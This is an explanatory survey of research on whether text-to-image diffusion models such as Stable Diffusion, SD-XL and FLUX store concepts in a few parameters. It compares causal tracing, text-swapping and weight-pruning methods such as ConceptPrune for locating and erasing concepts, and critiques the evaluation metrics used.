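# Localisation and entanglement of concept knowledge in diffusion models

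## What would it mean for a diffusion model to store a concept in a few parameters?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Most research in this area uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of models that can draw thousands of object classes, artists' styles and named people. In this literature, a concept is anything of this kind that a prompt can name and a viewer can recognise in the image. The ability to draw a concept is stored in the model's parameters, or weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether it is stored in a few of them or in very many.

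If a concept such as nudity or a living artist's style depended on only a few weights, developers could remove it from a finished model by deleting those weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Retraining on filtered images takes a lot of computation and only partly works. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) reports that retraining took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filtered model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts from 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

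### How the model makes a picture

Training starts from pictures with captions. The procedure mixes each picture with random noise and adjusts the weights until the network can predict the noise from the mixture. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, write the mixture at time t as

zₜ = αₜ z₀ + σₜ ε

where z₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and αₜ and σₜ set the proportions. Training minimises the squared difference between ε and the network's prediction, ε̂(zₜ, c, t), in which c stands for the prompt.

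To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise that remains and the sampler removes part of it. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) used 50 steps with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The network uses the same weights at every step, so changing a single weight affects the image many times, from the first rough layout to the last detail.

Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. A separate pair of networks compresses pictures into latents during training and expands the finished latent into pixels. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use a variant called flow matching, in which αₜ is 1 − σₜ and the network predicts a velocity. The velocity is the direction and speed at which the latent should move between noise and picture. Li and colleagues point out that the formula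 above covers both families.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a further network that turns each word or piece of a word into a vector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model whose developers trained it to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. At each step the sampler runs the denoising network twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

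guided prediction = ε̂(zₜ, t) + g [ε̂(zₜ, c, t) − ε̂(zₜ, t)], with g greater than 1

The difference in brackets is what the prompt contributes at that step. Several methods find or erase a concept by shrinking it or reversing its sign.

### The layers of the denoising network

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to XL is a UNet, a chain of blocks that shrinks the latent to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divides Stable Diffusion's UNet into 70 layers. Each layer outputs numbers called activations, which change with the prompt and the noise, whereas its weights are the same for every input.

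Cross-attention layers let the prompt influence the image. Each position in the latent has a query vector q, computed from the image so far. Each prompt vector c yields a key, k = Wₖc, and a value, v = Wᵥc, where Wₖ and Wᵥ are weight matrices. The layer compares every query with every key and gives each position a weighted mixture of the values, softmax(qkᵀ)v. The part of the latent that is turning into a church therefore receives most from the word "church".

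Self-attention layers do the same arithmetic as cross-attention, but their keys and values, like the queries, come from the image, so distant parts of the picture can be made consistent with one another. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar car pictures from Stable Diffusion, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. Self-attention contributed to the features of the car in both, while the contribution of cross-attention depended on the word. Editing cross-attention may therefore stop a name from producing a concept while leaving intact much of the model's ability to draw it.

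Feed-forward layers process each position separately. They multiply its vector by one matrix, apply a non-linear function, and multiply the result by a second matrix. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 of these layers. Residual layers, mostly convolutions that combine neighbouring positions, add their output to their input, which lets information pass through largely intact.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX replace the UNet used in older models with a diffusion transformer, a stack of attention and feed-forward blocks. The transformer processes prompt and image vectors together in the same attention layers and has no separate cross-attention layers, so findings about cross-attention in the older models have no exact counterpart in the newer ones.

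### The localisation hypothesis

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, state the hypothesis: "Knowledge is localized in a small number of components." A component is whatever unit an analysis examines. In their analysis it is a single weight, which they remove by setting it to 0. Under the hypothesis, once the components for a concept c are removed, the model "will not generate c and other concepts are unaffected".

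To say that a diffusion model stores a concept in a few parameters is to make two claims, which need different evidence. The first is that removing a small set of components removes the concept. An experimenter can check this by prompting for the concept and looking at the pictures, but this claim alone is easy to satisfy. Any network may contain a few weights without which it produces only static, and removing them would stop it from drawing parachutes, or anything else.

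The second claim, that other concepts survive, makes the hypothesis interesting. It is much harder to establish because it covers everything else a prompt can name, so researchers can only test a sample. They may test neighbour concepts, which are close to the target in meaning or in the model's activations (donkey for horse), or control concepts, which are unrelated to the target and reveal general damage. The object experiments of Nguyen and colleagues use ten classes, including church, chain saw, golf ball and tench. These classes are good controls for one another but poor neighbours, so the results would not show harm confined to other freshwater fish, for example.

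The second claim is also worded as all or nothing, but its proposers don't hold to it that strictly. They report in an appendix that removing an object slightly lowers accuracy on other classes, and they conclude that some of the removed weights probably serve several concepts. It makes more sense to treat the hypothesis as a matter of degree, comparing how much of the target concept is removed with how much other concepts are harmed.

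The hypothesis also doesn't specify what counts as small. In their 2024 experiments, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed 0.1% of components for objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Other researchers use different units. Li and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes methods that select single weights, neurons in cross-attention, modules of the text encoder, or whole transformer blocks. One layer out of 70 is 1.4% of the layers, but we can't tell whether that is more than 0.1% of the weights without knowing how large the layer is.

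### Few, close together, and used by one concept only

The hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues requires that a concept be stored in few weights and that other concepts not depend on those weights. It does not require the weights to lie close together in the network, although the word "localised" suggests a place, as when a neurologist localises a function to a region of the brain. Each of these three properties can occur without the others.

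The weights that ConceptPrune selects for a concept are few but scattered throughout the network. The method scores the weights in the second matrix of each of the 16 feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and zeroes those that matter most to the target concept. In the 2024 experiments, the selected weights made up less than 3% of the matrices searched and about 0.12% of the model, or about a million of the UNet's roughly 860 million weights. Chavhan and colleagues describe them as occupying "a very compact subspace", but because the weights are so spread out, "compact" can only mean few.

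Some of the scatter comes from the method. ConceptPrune ranks weights within each row of a matrix and takes at most a fixed percentage from any row at a given denoising step. Nguyen and colleagues also cap the number they remove from each row of each linear layer they edit. These caps prevent the selected weights from concentrating in a few rows, even if the concept is stored there. They also limit the total, so the small percentage is partly the experimenters' choice. The experimenters did find that a set of that size was enough to suppress the target.

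ConceptPrune's weights are not exclusive to one concept either. When Chavhan and colleagues erased the English springer from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, a few related dog breeds disappeared with it. Such concepts are entangled, meaning that they share components or representations, so changing one changes the other.

The text encoder is a better example of parameters that are close together but not exclusive to one concept. Basu and colleagues corrupted the name of a subject in the prompt, then restored one layer's activations at a time to see which layer would bring the subject back. In their 2023 experiments on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, only the first self-attention layer did so, at the last token of the subject's name. That same layer served objects, styles, colours and actions.

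In the UNet they found several such layers, which differed by kind of attribute. They called the knowledge distributed, meaning that it is spread across many components, none of them decisive alone. This conclusion does not contradict the localisation hypothesis, because it concerns layers and the hypothesis concerns weights. A concept that relied on a small fraction of the weights in every layer would be distributed across layers but could still count as localised in terms of weights.

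### The erasure methods used for comparison

Erasure is any change to a model that stops it from generating a target concept. Four methods recur as points of comparison.

ESD (Gandikota et al., 2023) retrains part of the UNet so that its prediction for the target moves away from the concept. It uses the bracketed difference above with the sign reversed. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the other layers.

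*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, which uses a closed-form formula to compute new key and value matrices for cross-attention without any training. After the edit, an artist's name produces the keys and values of a substitute such as "art".

*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECE, which adds a loop to UCE. After erasing a concept, RECE computes a new prompt vector that still brings the concept back, erases that too, and repeats.

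ConceptPrune changes a model only by zeroing weights in its feed-forward layers. Of the four methods, it comes closest to testing the localisation hypothesis directly, because it first looks for the weights that serve a concept and then zeroes them. ESD, UCE and RECE choose their layers in advance and rewrite the weights there. These three are still used as baselines, for example in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

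### The measures, and what they miss

**Classifier accuracy** is the share of generated images in which an image classifier, usually ResNet-50, recognises the concept named in the prompt. It misses anything outside the classifier's list of classes, and *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) points out that no classifier could cover every concept these models can draw. The score also needs a baseline. In the 2024 tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the intact Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 93.8% on the English springer but only 7.2% on the cassette player, so a score near zero after erasing cassette players is little evidence that the erasure worked. Nudity detectors work on the same principle and have a similar weakness, because their counts can't be compared directly between papers. With the same detector and the same benchmark of prompts, Nguyen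 and colleagues counted 798 exposed body parts in images from the intact Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Gong and colleagues, also in 2024, counted 646.

**CLIP score** is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and its prompt. Researchers usually average it over captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to see whether an edited model still follows prompts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) objects that most things in COCO are only weakly related to the erased concept. A model could lose the ability to generate every closely related concept and still have about the same average score.

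**FID**, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of generated images with a reference set. An image-recognition network, Inception, converts both sets into feature vectors, and with means μ and covariances Σ the distance is

‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

where r marks the reference images and g the generated ones. Lower is supposed to be better. But the number merges fidelity and diversity, as *CADMA* (2026) notes, and it can move the wrong way. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 more denoising steps, which generally improved the pictures, and its FID on COCO got worse. In 2024 Nguyen and colleagues obtained an FID of 12.4 from Stable Diffusion 1.4 after deleting weights for nudity, against 14.1 for the intact model. It would be rash to infer that the deletion improved the model.

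Papers can also compute FID against different reference sets. For UCE applied to nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report an FID of 14.6, while Gong and colleagues (2024) report 1.8, measured against the unedited model's output. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, reject FID for judging erasure because the Inception network it uses was trained on ImageNet and so is poorly suited to prompts outside the usual benchmark.

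**LPIPS** compares two individual images using the features of a neural network, and a higher value means they look less alike. Researchers give the original and edited models the same prompt and starting noise, then measure how much the image changes. This catches changes that averages hide. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase artists from Stable Diffusion in 2023, going from 1 artist to 50 barely changed the CLIP score, from 31.35 to 31.22, but raised LPIPS from 0.05 to 0.22. LPIPS doesn't measure whether a change does any harm. If a church's tower moves to the other side, LPIPS counts that as a difference even though the image still shows a church.

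## Which layers carry a concept?

Researchers can search for a concept in whole layers before they search single weights. Stable Diffusion 1.4's UNet has 70 layers, few enough to test one at a time. Researchers have done this in several ways, and they often identify different layers of the same model depending on the method.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing comes from research on language models, where it pointed to a few neighbouring feed-forward layers as the store of factual knowledge. In 2023, Basu and colleagues adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They ran the model on each caption in three ways:

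1. In the clean run, the model receives the caption as usual, for example "airplane in the style of van gogh". The experimenters keep the activations of every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word embedding of the subject, the vector that stands for "van gogh". The picture loses the style.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the word again but overwrite one layer's activations with those from the clean run, at every denoising step.

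If restoring a layer brings the style back, that layer counts as causal. The experimenters repeat this test for each layer. In the text encoder, they restore each layer at one token at a time.

CLIP provides the score. The quantity of interest is the average indirect effect,

AIE = |CLIPScore(x_restored, c) − CLIPScore(x_corrupted, c)|

where c is the original caption and the two x's are the finished pictures. The corrupted picture is the same whichever layer the experimenters restore, so they ranked layers by the first term alone. They also needed a cut-off. For ten captions of each type, people judged whether the restored pictures matched the caption, and the experimenters noted which layers passed for all ten. The lowest average CLIP score among those layers became the threshold for the full set. The line between causal and non-causal layers therefore rests on a small number of human judgements.

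The full set had 168 captions for objects (24 everyday things in 7 places), 560 for style, 560 for colour and 56 for action (14 animals doing 4 things). Basu and colleagues also wrote captions about viewpoint and number but left them out, because the intact model often got these wrong and a restored run would have had no correct image to recover.

Causal layers were spread across the UNet, with more of them in the second half, where the network enlarges the latent again. They differed by type of concept. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. A residual layer in the first half was among the causal layers for objects, and a nearby feed-forward layer was among those for colour. Most cross-attention layers were not causal, which is surprising, since the prompt enters the UNet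 through them.

The result was much simpler in the text encoder, where the first self-attention layer was the only one of 24 layers to pass the test, whatever the type of concept. Basu and colleagues found the equivalent layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose CLIP encoder is larger, and used the location for closed-form edits.

These results describe types of concept, because the scores are averages over all objects or all styles. They can't show whether two objects, such as bicycles and bananas, depend on different layers.

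### Tracing fails in newer models

The single causal layer in the text encoder is specific to the early models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on SD-XL and on DeepFloyd IF, a UNet model from Stability AI, and found no such layer in either model's text encoder.

Whether a model has a single causal layer may depend on its text encoders. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 each use one CLIP encoder, SD-XL uses two side by side, and DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model. In 2024 Basu and colleagues concluded that a single causal layer appears only when a model relies on just one CLIP encoder. In CLIP's encoder each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the last token of a name can carry the whole name. In T5 information flows in both directions, and several tokens may each carry part of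 the subject. Restoring only one of them would then not be enough.

Tracing the UNets also gave uneven results. Causal layers were dense in the Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 models but made up only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL. No layer in DeepFloyd had a strong effect.

### Changing the text that a layer receives

Basu and colleagues therefore tried a different intervention, LocoGen, in the same 2024 paper. It leaves the prompt uncorrupted and works only on cross-attention layers. Normally every cross-attention layer in a UNet receives the same text vectors, but LocoGen gives a few neighbouring layers the vectors of a different prompt. To find the layers that control Van Gogh's style, for example, it gives the chosen layers the vectors for "a painting" and the other cross-attention layers those for "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears from the image, the chosen layers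 control it.

The search covers every window of m adjacent layers and keeps the one whose pictures have the lowest CLIP score with the original prompt. The experimenters then look for the smallest m that works. Allowing only adjacent layers keeps the search manageable. With m = 5, SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers have 66 windows, compared with about 12 million possible sets of five. This restriction also means LocoGen can't find a concept that depends on, say, one early layer and one late one.

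In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two consecutive cross-attention layers out of 16 were enough to control a concept. They started at layer 8 for style, and at layer 6 for objects and for what the paper calls facts, such as who the British monarch is. Stable Diffusion 2.1 required three layers, starting at layer 8 for style and objects and at layer 7 for facts. In SD-XL, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style, and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on pictures from Midjourney, had the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which suggests that the architecture matters more than the later training.

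Other work on SD-XL also separates what a picture shows from how it looks. *Abstract-LoRA* (2026) cites B-LoRA, a 2024 method for adapting the model to new images, as linking one block of SD-XL to content and another to style.

To check LocoGen, five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, one made with the swapped text and one without. Basu and colleagues report that the raters confirmed the effect in 92.58% of cases, but this counts any rating above 1 on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete removal or replacement). For facts, 86.7% of ratings were 4 or 5, compared with only 37.5% for style, where just 13.9% were a 5. In most cases, then, swapping the text in the chosen layers weakened an artist's style without removing it. The study covered Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, OpenJourney and SD-XL.

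In DeepFloyd, by contrast, the location depended on the individual prompt: layer 12 for Van Gogh but layer 16 for Monet, and layer 6 for the British monarch but layer 12 for the president of the United States. Basu and colleagues treat this as an exception to a regular pattern, but it is more encouraging for the localisation hypothesis than the SD-XL result. In SD-XL, LocoGen finds layers that control style in general, including both Van Gogh's and Monet's, so switching them off would remove both styles.

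### Written words

Layer-level results are unusually clear for lettering inside a picture, such as the word on a shop sign. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used pairs of prompts that differed only in the word on the sign. While the model generated an image from the first prompt, they gave one attention layer at a time the text input, or the saved text keys and values, from the second. A text-recognition program then checked which word appeared.

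Three of SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers responded strongly (layers 55 to 57), as did one of 22 in DeepFloyd (layer 17) and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3 (layer 10). The parameters involved make up 0.61% of SD-XL (15.7 million parameters), 0.21% of DeepFloyd and 0.23% of Stable Diffusion 3.

The experiment on the number of layers in SD-XL shows how sharp the boundary is. Text accuracy here is an F1 score that compares the characters in the picture with those in the new word. SSIM measures similarity to the original picture by comparing brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

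| SD-XL layers that receive the new prompt | Accuracy for the new word | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 55 and 56 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 55 to 57 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| all 70 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Intervening on three layers changes the word almost as well as intervening on 70, and leaves much more of the picture unchanged. The accuracies are low throughout because SD-XL spells badly.

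Staniszewski and colleagues also tested whether these layers affect anything else, by giving the layers a prompt with a new word and a new setting. The word in the picture changed, but the setting stayed the same. In SD-XL, the picture's similarity to the original description of the setting was 0.724, compared with 0.727 when the layers received the original prompt. This is better evidence of specialisation than LocoGen provides, because it checks what the layers do not control. But the layers specialise in all lettering, and the same ones produce both "Love" and "STOP". Even DeepFloyd, where the layers for style varied from artist to artist, had one layer for all words.

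### Diffusion transformers

LocoGen relies on every cross-attention layer receiving the same text vectors. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the text vectors differ from block to block because each block updates them together with the image vectors. Inserting a second prompt's original text vectors into one block would give that block a kind of input it never normally receives. Experimenters have to run the model on the second prompt as well, save the text vectors that reach that block, and insert those. Staniszewski and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion 3.

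Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, first rank the blocks by a cheaper measurement and use swapping only as a check. Their measure, attention contribution, estimates how much a word in the prompt adds to the image at a given block. Attention layers run several copies of the same arithmetic side by side, known as heads. For word j and image position i, the contribution is

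contᵢⱼ = ‖ Σₕ attnʰᵢⱼ vʰⱼ Wʰₒ ‖

where attnʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight in head h, vʰⱼ is the word's value vector and Wʰₒ is the matrix that turns the head's result into an update of the image. The sum is the vector that the word adds at that position, and the formula takes its length. Zarei and colleagues average this over image positions, prompts and random seeds for the words that name the concept. They then take the K blocks with the highest scores and give them a neutral prompt, such as "a character" in place of "the Batman", to see whether the concept disappears.

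The tests covered 1,108 artists, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities, 20 landmarks, 40 animals and 50 kinds of unsafe content. The models were the transformers FLUX (57 blocks), PixArt-α (28) and SANA (10). PixArt-α still takes in its prompt through cross-attention. For most categories, the vision-language model LLaVA classified each picture by whether it contained the concept. For style, the tests used CSD, a measure of stylistic similarity.

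In SANA, a narrow set of blocks scored highest for most concepts, while in PixArt-α the high scores were spread more widely. In FLUX, giving neutral text to just two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters. Swapping the prompt in the same number of FLUX blocks removed animals less often than characters, landmarks or celebrities, so in that sense animals were more diffuse. Part of that gap may come from the substitute prompt, since "an animal" could sometimes produce the original animal anyway, whereas "a character" is less likely to produce Batman.

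The number of blocks that carry a style varied by artist, even within a single model. In PixArt-α, using neutral text in four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists. Picasso typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about 12, nearly half the model. Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists of artists grouped by the number of blocks they needed and asked it to find a pattern. It suggested that abstract, simple styles need few blocks and that detailed, textured ones need many. This fits the examples of James Turrell and Patrick Caulfield, who needed few blocks, and Monet and Van Gogh, who needed more. The pattern is best treated as a hypothesis, because the only evidence for it is some pictures and a language model's answer about lists of names.

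Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a brute-force search in PixArt-α, which tried every window of six consecutive blocks. The best window lowered the style score of 0.848 by 0.081, while the six blocks with the highest attention contribution lowered it by 0.070. The ranking takes about one twenty-eighth of the time and achieves most of the reduction, but the blocks where a word contributes most evidently don't always have the largest effect.

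In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped the text given to large groups of blocks in FLUX. The model has 19 blocks that keep separate weights for text and image, followed by 38 that process both with the same weights. New text in blocks 1 to 19 never changed the picture's object or its look. In blocks 20 to 29 it changed the object in 100% of pictures, and in blocks 30 to 57 it changed the look in 95%. Yang and colleagues call the second effect style, but their test prompts varied only the colour of an object, so the result may not hold for artistic styles such as Van Gogh's. The division between object and style was also less clear in their further experiments. When they trained small add-on matrices to reproduce a particular subject, using only blocks 20 to 29 often lost the subject's identity. Including blocks 30 to 32 preserved it better but brought in some of the original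 picture's style.

### Why the methods disagree

Other measurements in the same transformers identify different layers. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) set the keys and values of three consecutive attention layers to zero and recorded how far the CLIP score fell over 100 COCO captions. In FLUX, the score fell most for layers 1 to 3, which are in the range where Yang and colleagues found no effect. *Seg4Diff* (2025) measured the size of the value vectors and how well each layer's attention outlines the objects in a picture. By these measures, the strongest layers in FLUX are 12 and 17, which are also in that range.

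| Model | What the experimenters did | Type of concept | Layers or blocks found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | restored one layer | objects, style, colour, action | many of 70, varying by type | Basu and colleagues, 2023 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | swapped the text | style; objects and facts | 2 of 16, from layer 8; 2 of 16, from layer 6 | Basu and colleagues, 2024 |
| SD-XL | swapped the text | style; objects | 3 of 70, from layer 45; 5 of 70, from layer 15 | Basu and colleagues, 2024 |
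| SD-XL | swapped the text | written words | 55 to 57 of 70 | Staniszewski and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepFloyd IF | swapped the text | style | from layer 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | Basu and colleagues, 2024 |
| DeepFloyd IF | swapped the text | written words | 17 of 22 | Staniszewski and colleagues, 2025 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | swapped text keys and values | written words | 10 of 24 | Staniszewski and colleagues, 2025 |
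| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | set keys and values to zero | any caption | 18 to 20 | *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, 2026 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | measured values and attention | objects in general | 9 | *Seg4Diff*, 2025 |
| PixArt-α | ranked by attention, then swapped the text | style | 4 of 28 for about 80% of artists, about 12 for Van Gogh | Zarei and colleagues, 2025 |
| FLUX | swapped the text | objects; colour | 20 to 29 of 57; 30 to 57 | Yang and colleagues, 2025 |
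| FLUX | set keys and values to zero | any caption | 1 to 3 | *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, 2026 |
| FLUX | measured values and attention | objects in general | 12 and 17 | *Seg4Diff*, 2025 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the interventions test different things. Restoring a layer tests whether its activations are enough to bring a concept back when the subject's name is corrupted. Swapping the text tests whether the concept depends on the original text at that layer when the rest of the network still receives it. If either of two layers can supply a concept alone, restoring one brings the concept back, but swapping the text at one changes nothing because the other compensates. If the concept requires both layers, restoring one isn't enough to bring it back, but swapping the text at one changes the picture.

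Most cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1 failed the restoration test in 2023, yet in 2024 two of them were enough to control style. The results may differ because, in the restoration test, a single clean layer had to overcome the effect of 15 others that were still receiving a corrupted word.

The conflicting results on FLUX have a similar explanation. Setting keys and values to zero in the first layers disturbs every later layer, whatever the caption. The resulting ranking shows which layers the model depends on most, and those needn't be specific to any concept. When Yang and colleagues swapped the text in the first 19 blocks, the later blocks still received the original prompt and could steer the image back towards it.

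None of these interventions shows that a layer stores a concept. The activations that causal tracing copies from the clean run also depend on all the earlier layers, so a layer that only passed on its input could still appear to store the concept. This is a particular concern for residual layers, because they add their output to their input. If the copied activations include that sum, restoring them also restores what the earlier layers computed.

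In a 2023 experiment, Basu and colleagues restored a residual layer in the first half of Stable Diffusion 1.4's UNet and replaced the entire text with noise in every cross-attention layer after it. The right object still appeared in the examples they show, so the activations at that stage already determined what the object would be. But the knowledge of how to draw it could lie in the earlier layers, which produced those activations, or in the later layers, which turned them into a picture.

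Swapping has a similar limit. It locates the point where the text takes effect, but a cross-attention layer might only pass "Van Gogh" on to other layers that contain the information needed to produce the brushstrokes.

Attention is even less direct evidence, because measuring it changes nothing in the model. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen-Image, a transformer whose text encoder is a language model built for chat. The encoder wraps each prompt in a chat template, which leaves five extra tokens after the user's words. On a benchmark of 553 short prompts, 76% of the attention from image to text went to those five tokens. Yet at the encoder's output, they contain almost no information about the prompt. Replacing them with an average taken over 100 other prompts barely changed the typical picture.

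Li and colleagues traced an indirect route through Qwen-Image by blocking and transplanting activations. The meaning of the prompt enters the image in the first block. In the second block, the template tokens pick up the object's identity from the image, and deeper blocks then use those tokens to maintain it. Many of the heads that attend most to the user's words have little effect. Removing a quarter of all heads, chosen by that criterion, during the late denoising steps lowered accuracy on the benchmark by only 1.4 points.

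This is a reason for caution about methods based on attention, though it doesn't refute attention contribution. Zarei and colleagues include the value vectors as well as the attention weights in their formula, and they used swapping to confirm the blocks they had identified. But the formula counts only the words that name the concept, so in a model like Qwen-Image it would miss everything that travels through the template tokens. FLUX and PixArt-α have no such tokens, though other parts of their input could play a similar role.

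More recently, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer ordinary-language questions about the finished picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At step 6 of 28, it could often correctly answer questions about details that were still blurred or invisible. The activations therefore contain information about a picture's details well before anyone can see them, but this doesn't show which weights put that information there.

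Yamamoto and colleagues then used gradients through the language model to estimate how much each component of the image model contributes to a named attribute. Intervening on the top-ranked components changed that attribute in the pictures. The ranking varied substantially between attributes, as it had in Stable Diffusion 1.4 three years earlier.

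## How are the individual weights behind a concept found?

Researchers run the model a limited number of times, compute a score for every weight at once, and zero the weights that score highest. They can't test weights one at a time, as they do layers, because the UNet of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has roughly 860 million of them and every test means running the model again. The methods differ mainly in what the score measures.

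### Weights whose removal makes a subject appear

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) described an early search of this kind in *Cones*. They wanted Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw a particular subject, such as someone's own cat, from a few photographs, rather than to erase a concept. The usual way is to retrain the model until a made-up word in the prompt produces that cat, but they got a similar result by setting some of the model's existing weights to zero.

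They searched the key and value matrices of the attention layers. Their starting point is a loss L, which is low when the model reproduces the photographed subject and still draws other things of the same kind normally. They call a weight θ a "concept neuron" if

θ · ∂L/∂θ > 0

The gradient ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises. If the product of the weight and its gradient is positive, moving the weight towards zero lowers the loss, so the model gets better at drawing the subject.

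A gradient is only reliable for small changes, so Liu and colleagues shrink the weights in several small steps, add up the products, and select the weights whose total exceeds a threshold. In their 2023 experiments, this selected about 1.3% of the attention weights for one subject and 7% for four. These percentages depend on the threshold, since requiring only a positive product would select any weight whose shrinking helped even slightly.

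The name "concept neuron" is misleading here, because these weights can't be where the model stored the cat. The model had not learned that particular cat, and the cat appears when the weights are removed. Different sets of weights can also work about equally well. Liu and colleagues searched for the weights for a cat and a wooden pot separately and combined the two sets, then searched for both subjects together. The two approaches performed similarly, but the resulting sets shared only 53% of their weights.

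### Neurons that respond to an artist's name

In 2024, Basu and colleagues examined the two cross-attention layers that their text-swapping method had linked to style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each key or value vector in these layers has 1,280 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They computed these vectors for prompts with an artist's name and for the same prompts without it.

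Basu and colleagues then calculated a z-score for each neuron, the difference between the two averages relative to how much the values vary. They ranked the neurons by the absolute value of this score and switched off the top 30, 50 or 100 during generation. Switching off more neurons weakened the artist's style further but also lowered the quality of the pictures. They suggest that some of these neurons also carry information about other visual attributes.

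A z-score measures how consistently a neuron responds to a name, not how much the neuron affects the picture. A neuron that always moves from 0.10 to 0.12 when "Van Gogh" is in the prompt can have a higher z-score than one that moves from about 1 to about 2 but varies a lot. Switching off the second neuron might still change the picture more. Neurons are also a coarse unit, because switching one off has the same effect as zeroing a whole row of the weight matrix.

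### Comparing a target prompt with a reference prompt

ConceptPrune scores individual weights with a method that Chavhan and colleagues took from Wanda, which makes language models smaller by removing the lowest-scoring weights. A weight scores low if it is close to zero or if the input it multiplies is usually close to zero, because it then contributes little. ConceptPrune removes some of the highest-scoring weights.

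In the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, where ConceptPrune searches, the weight Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i. For a set of prompts P, its score at one denoising step is

Sᵢⱼ(P) = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Hⱼ(P)‖

where Hⱼ(P) lists the values of input j at every image position for every prompt in the set, and ‖Hⱼ(P)‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Chavhan and colleagues compute this score for target prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh", and for reference prompts, such as "a cat". To erase an object, they compare prompts such as "a parachute in a garden" and "a garden". They select a weight at a given step if it meets two conditions:

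- Its target score is among the top k% in its row of the matrix.
- Its target score is higher than its reference score.

They then zero every weight selected at any of the early denoising steps. In the 2024 experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, k was 2% for objects and styles, and the selection covered the first 10 of 50 steps. For nudity they used 1% and nine steps. The selected weights made up less than 3% of the matrices searched, compared with the 20% expected if each of ten steps had selected a different 2%. This suggests that many of the same weights recur from step to step, although the comparison with the reference prompts also lowers the total by removing some weights.

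That comparison is weaker than it looks. The same |Wᵢⱼ| appears in both scores, so it cancels, and the condition becomes

‖Hⱼ(target)‖ > ‖Hⱼ(reference)‖

The result of this comparison depends only on the input, so all the weights that multiply input j pass or fail together. Any increase over the reference prompts is enough to pass. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies an input whose size is 10.0 for the reference prompts and 10.1 for the target prompts. Its scores are 5.00 and 5.05, so it passes and has a good chance of being in the top 2% of its row, even though its input barely depends on the concept. If another weight of 0.5 multiplies an input whose size rises from 0.5 to 3, its target score is only 1.5, so ConceptPrune may leave it in place even though its input responds far more to the concept.

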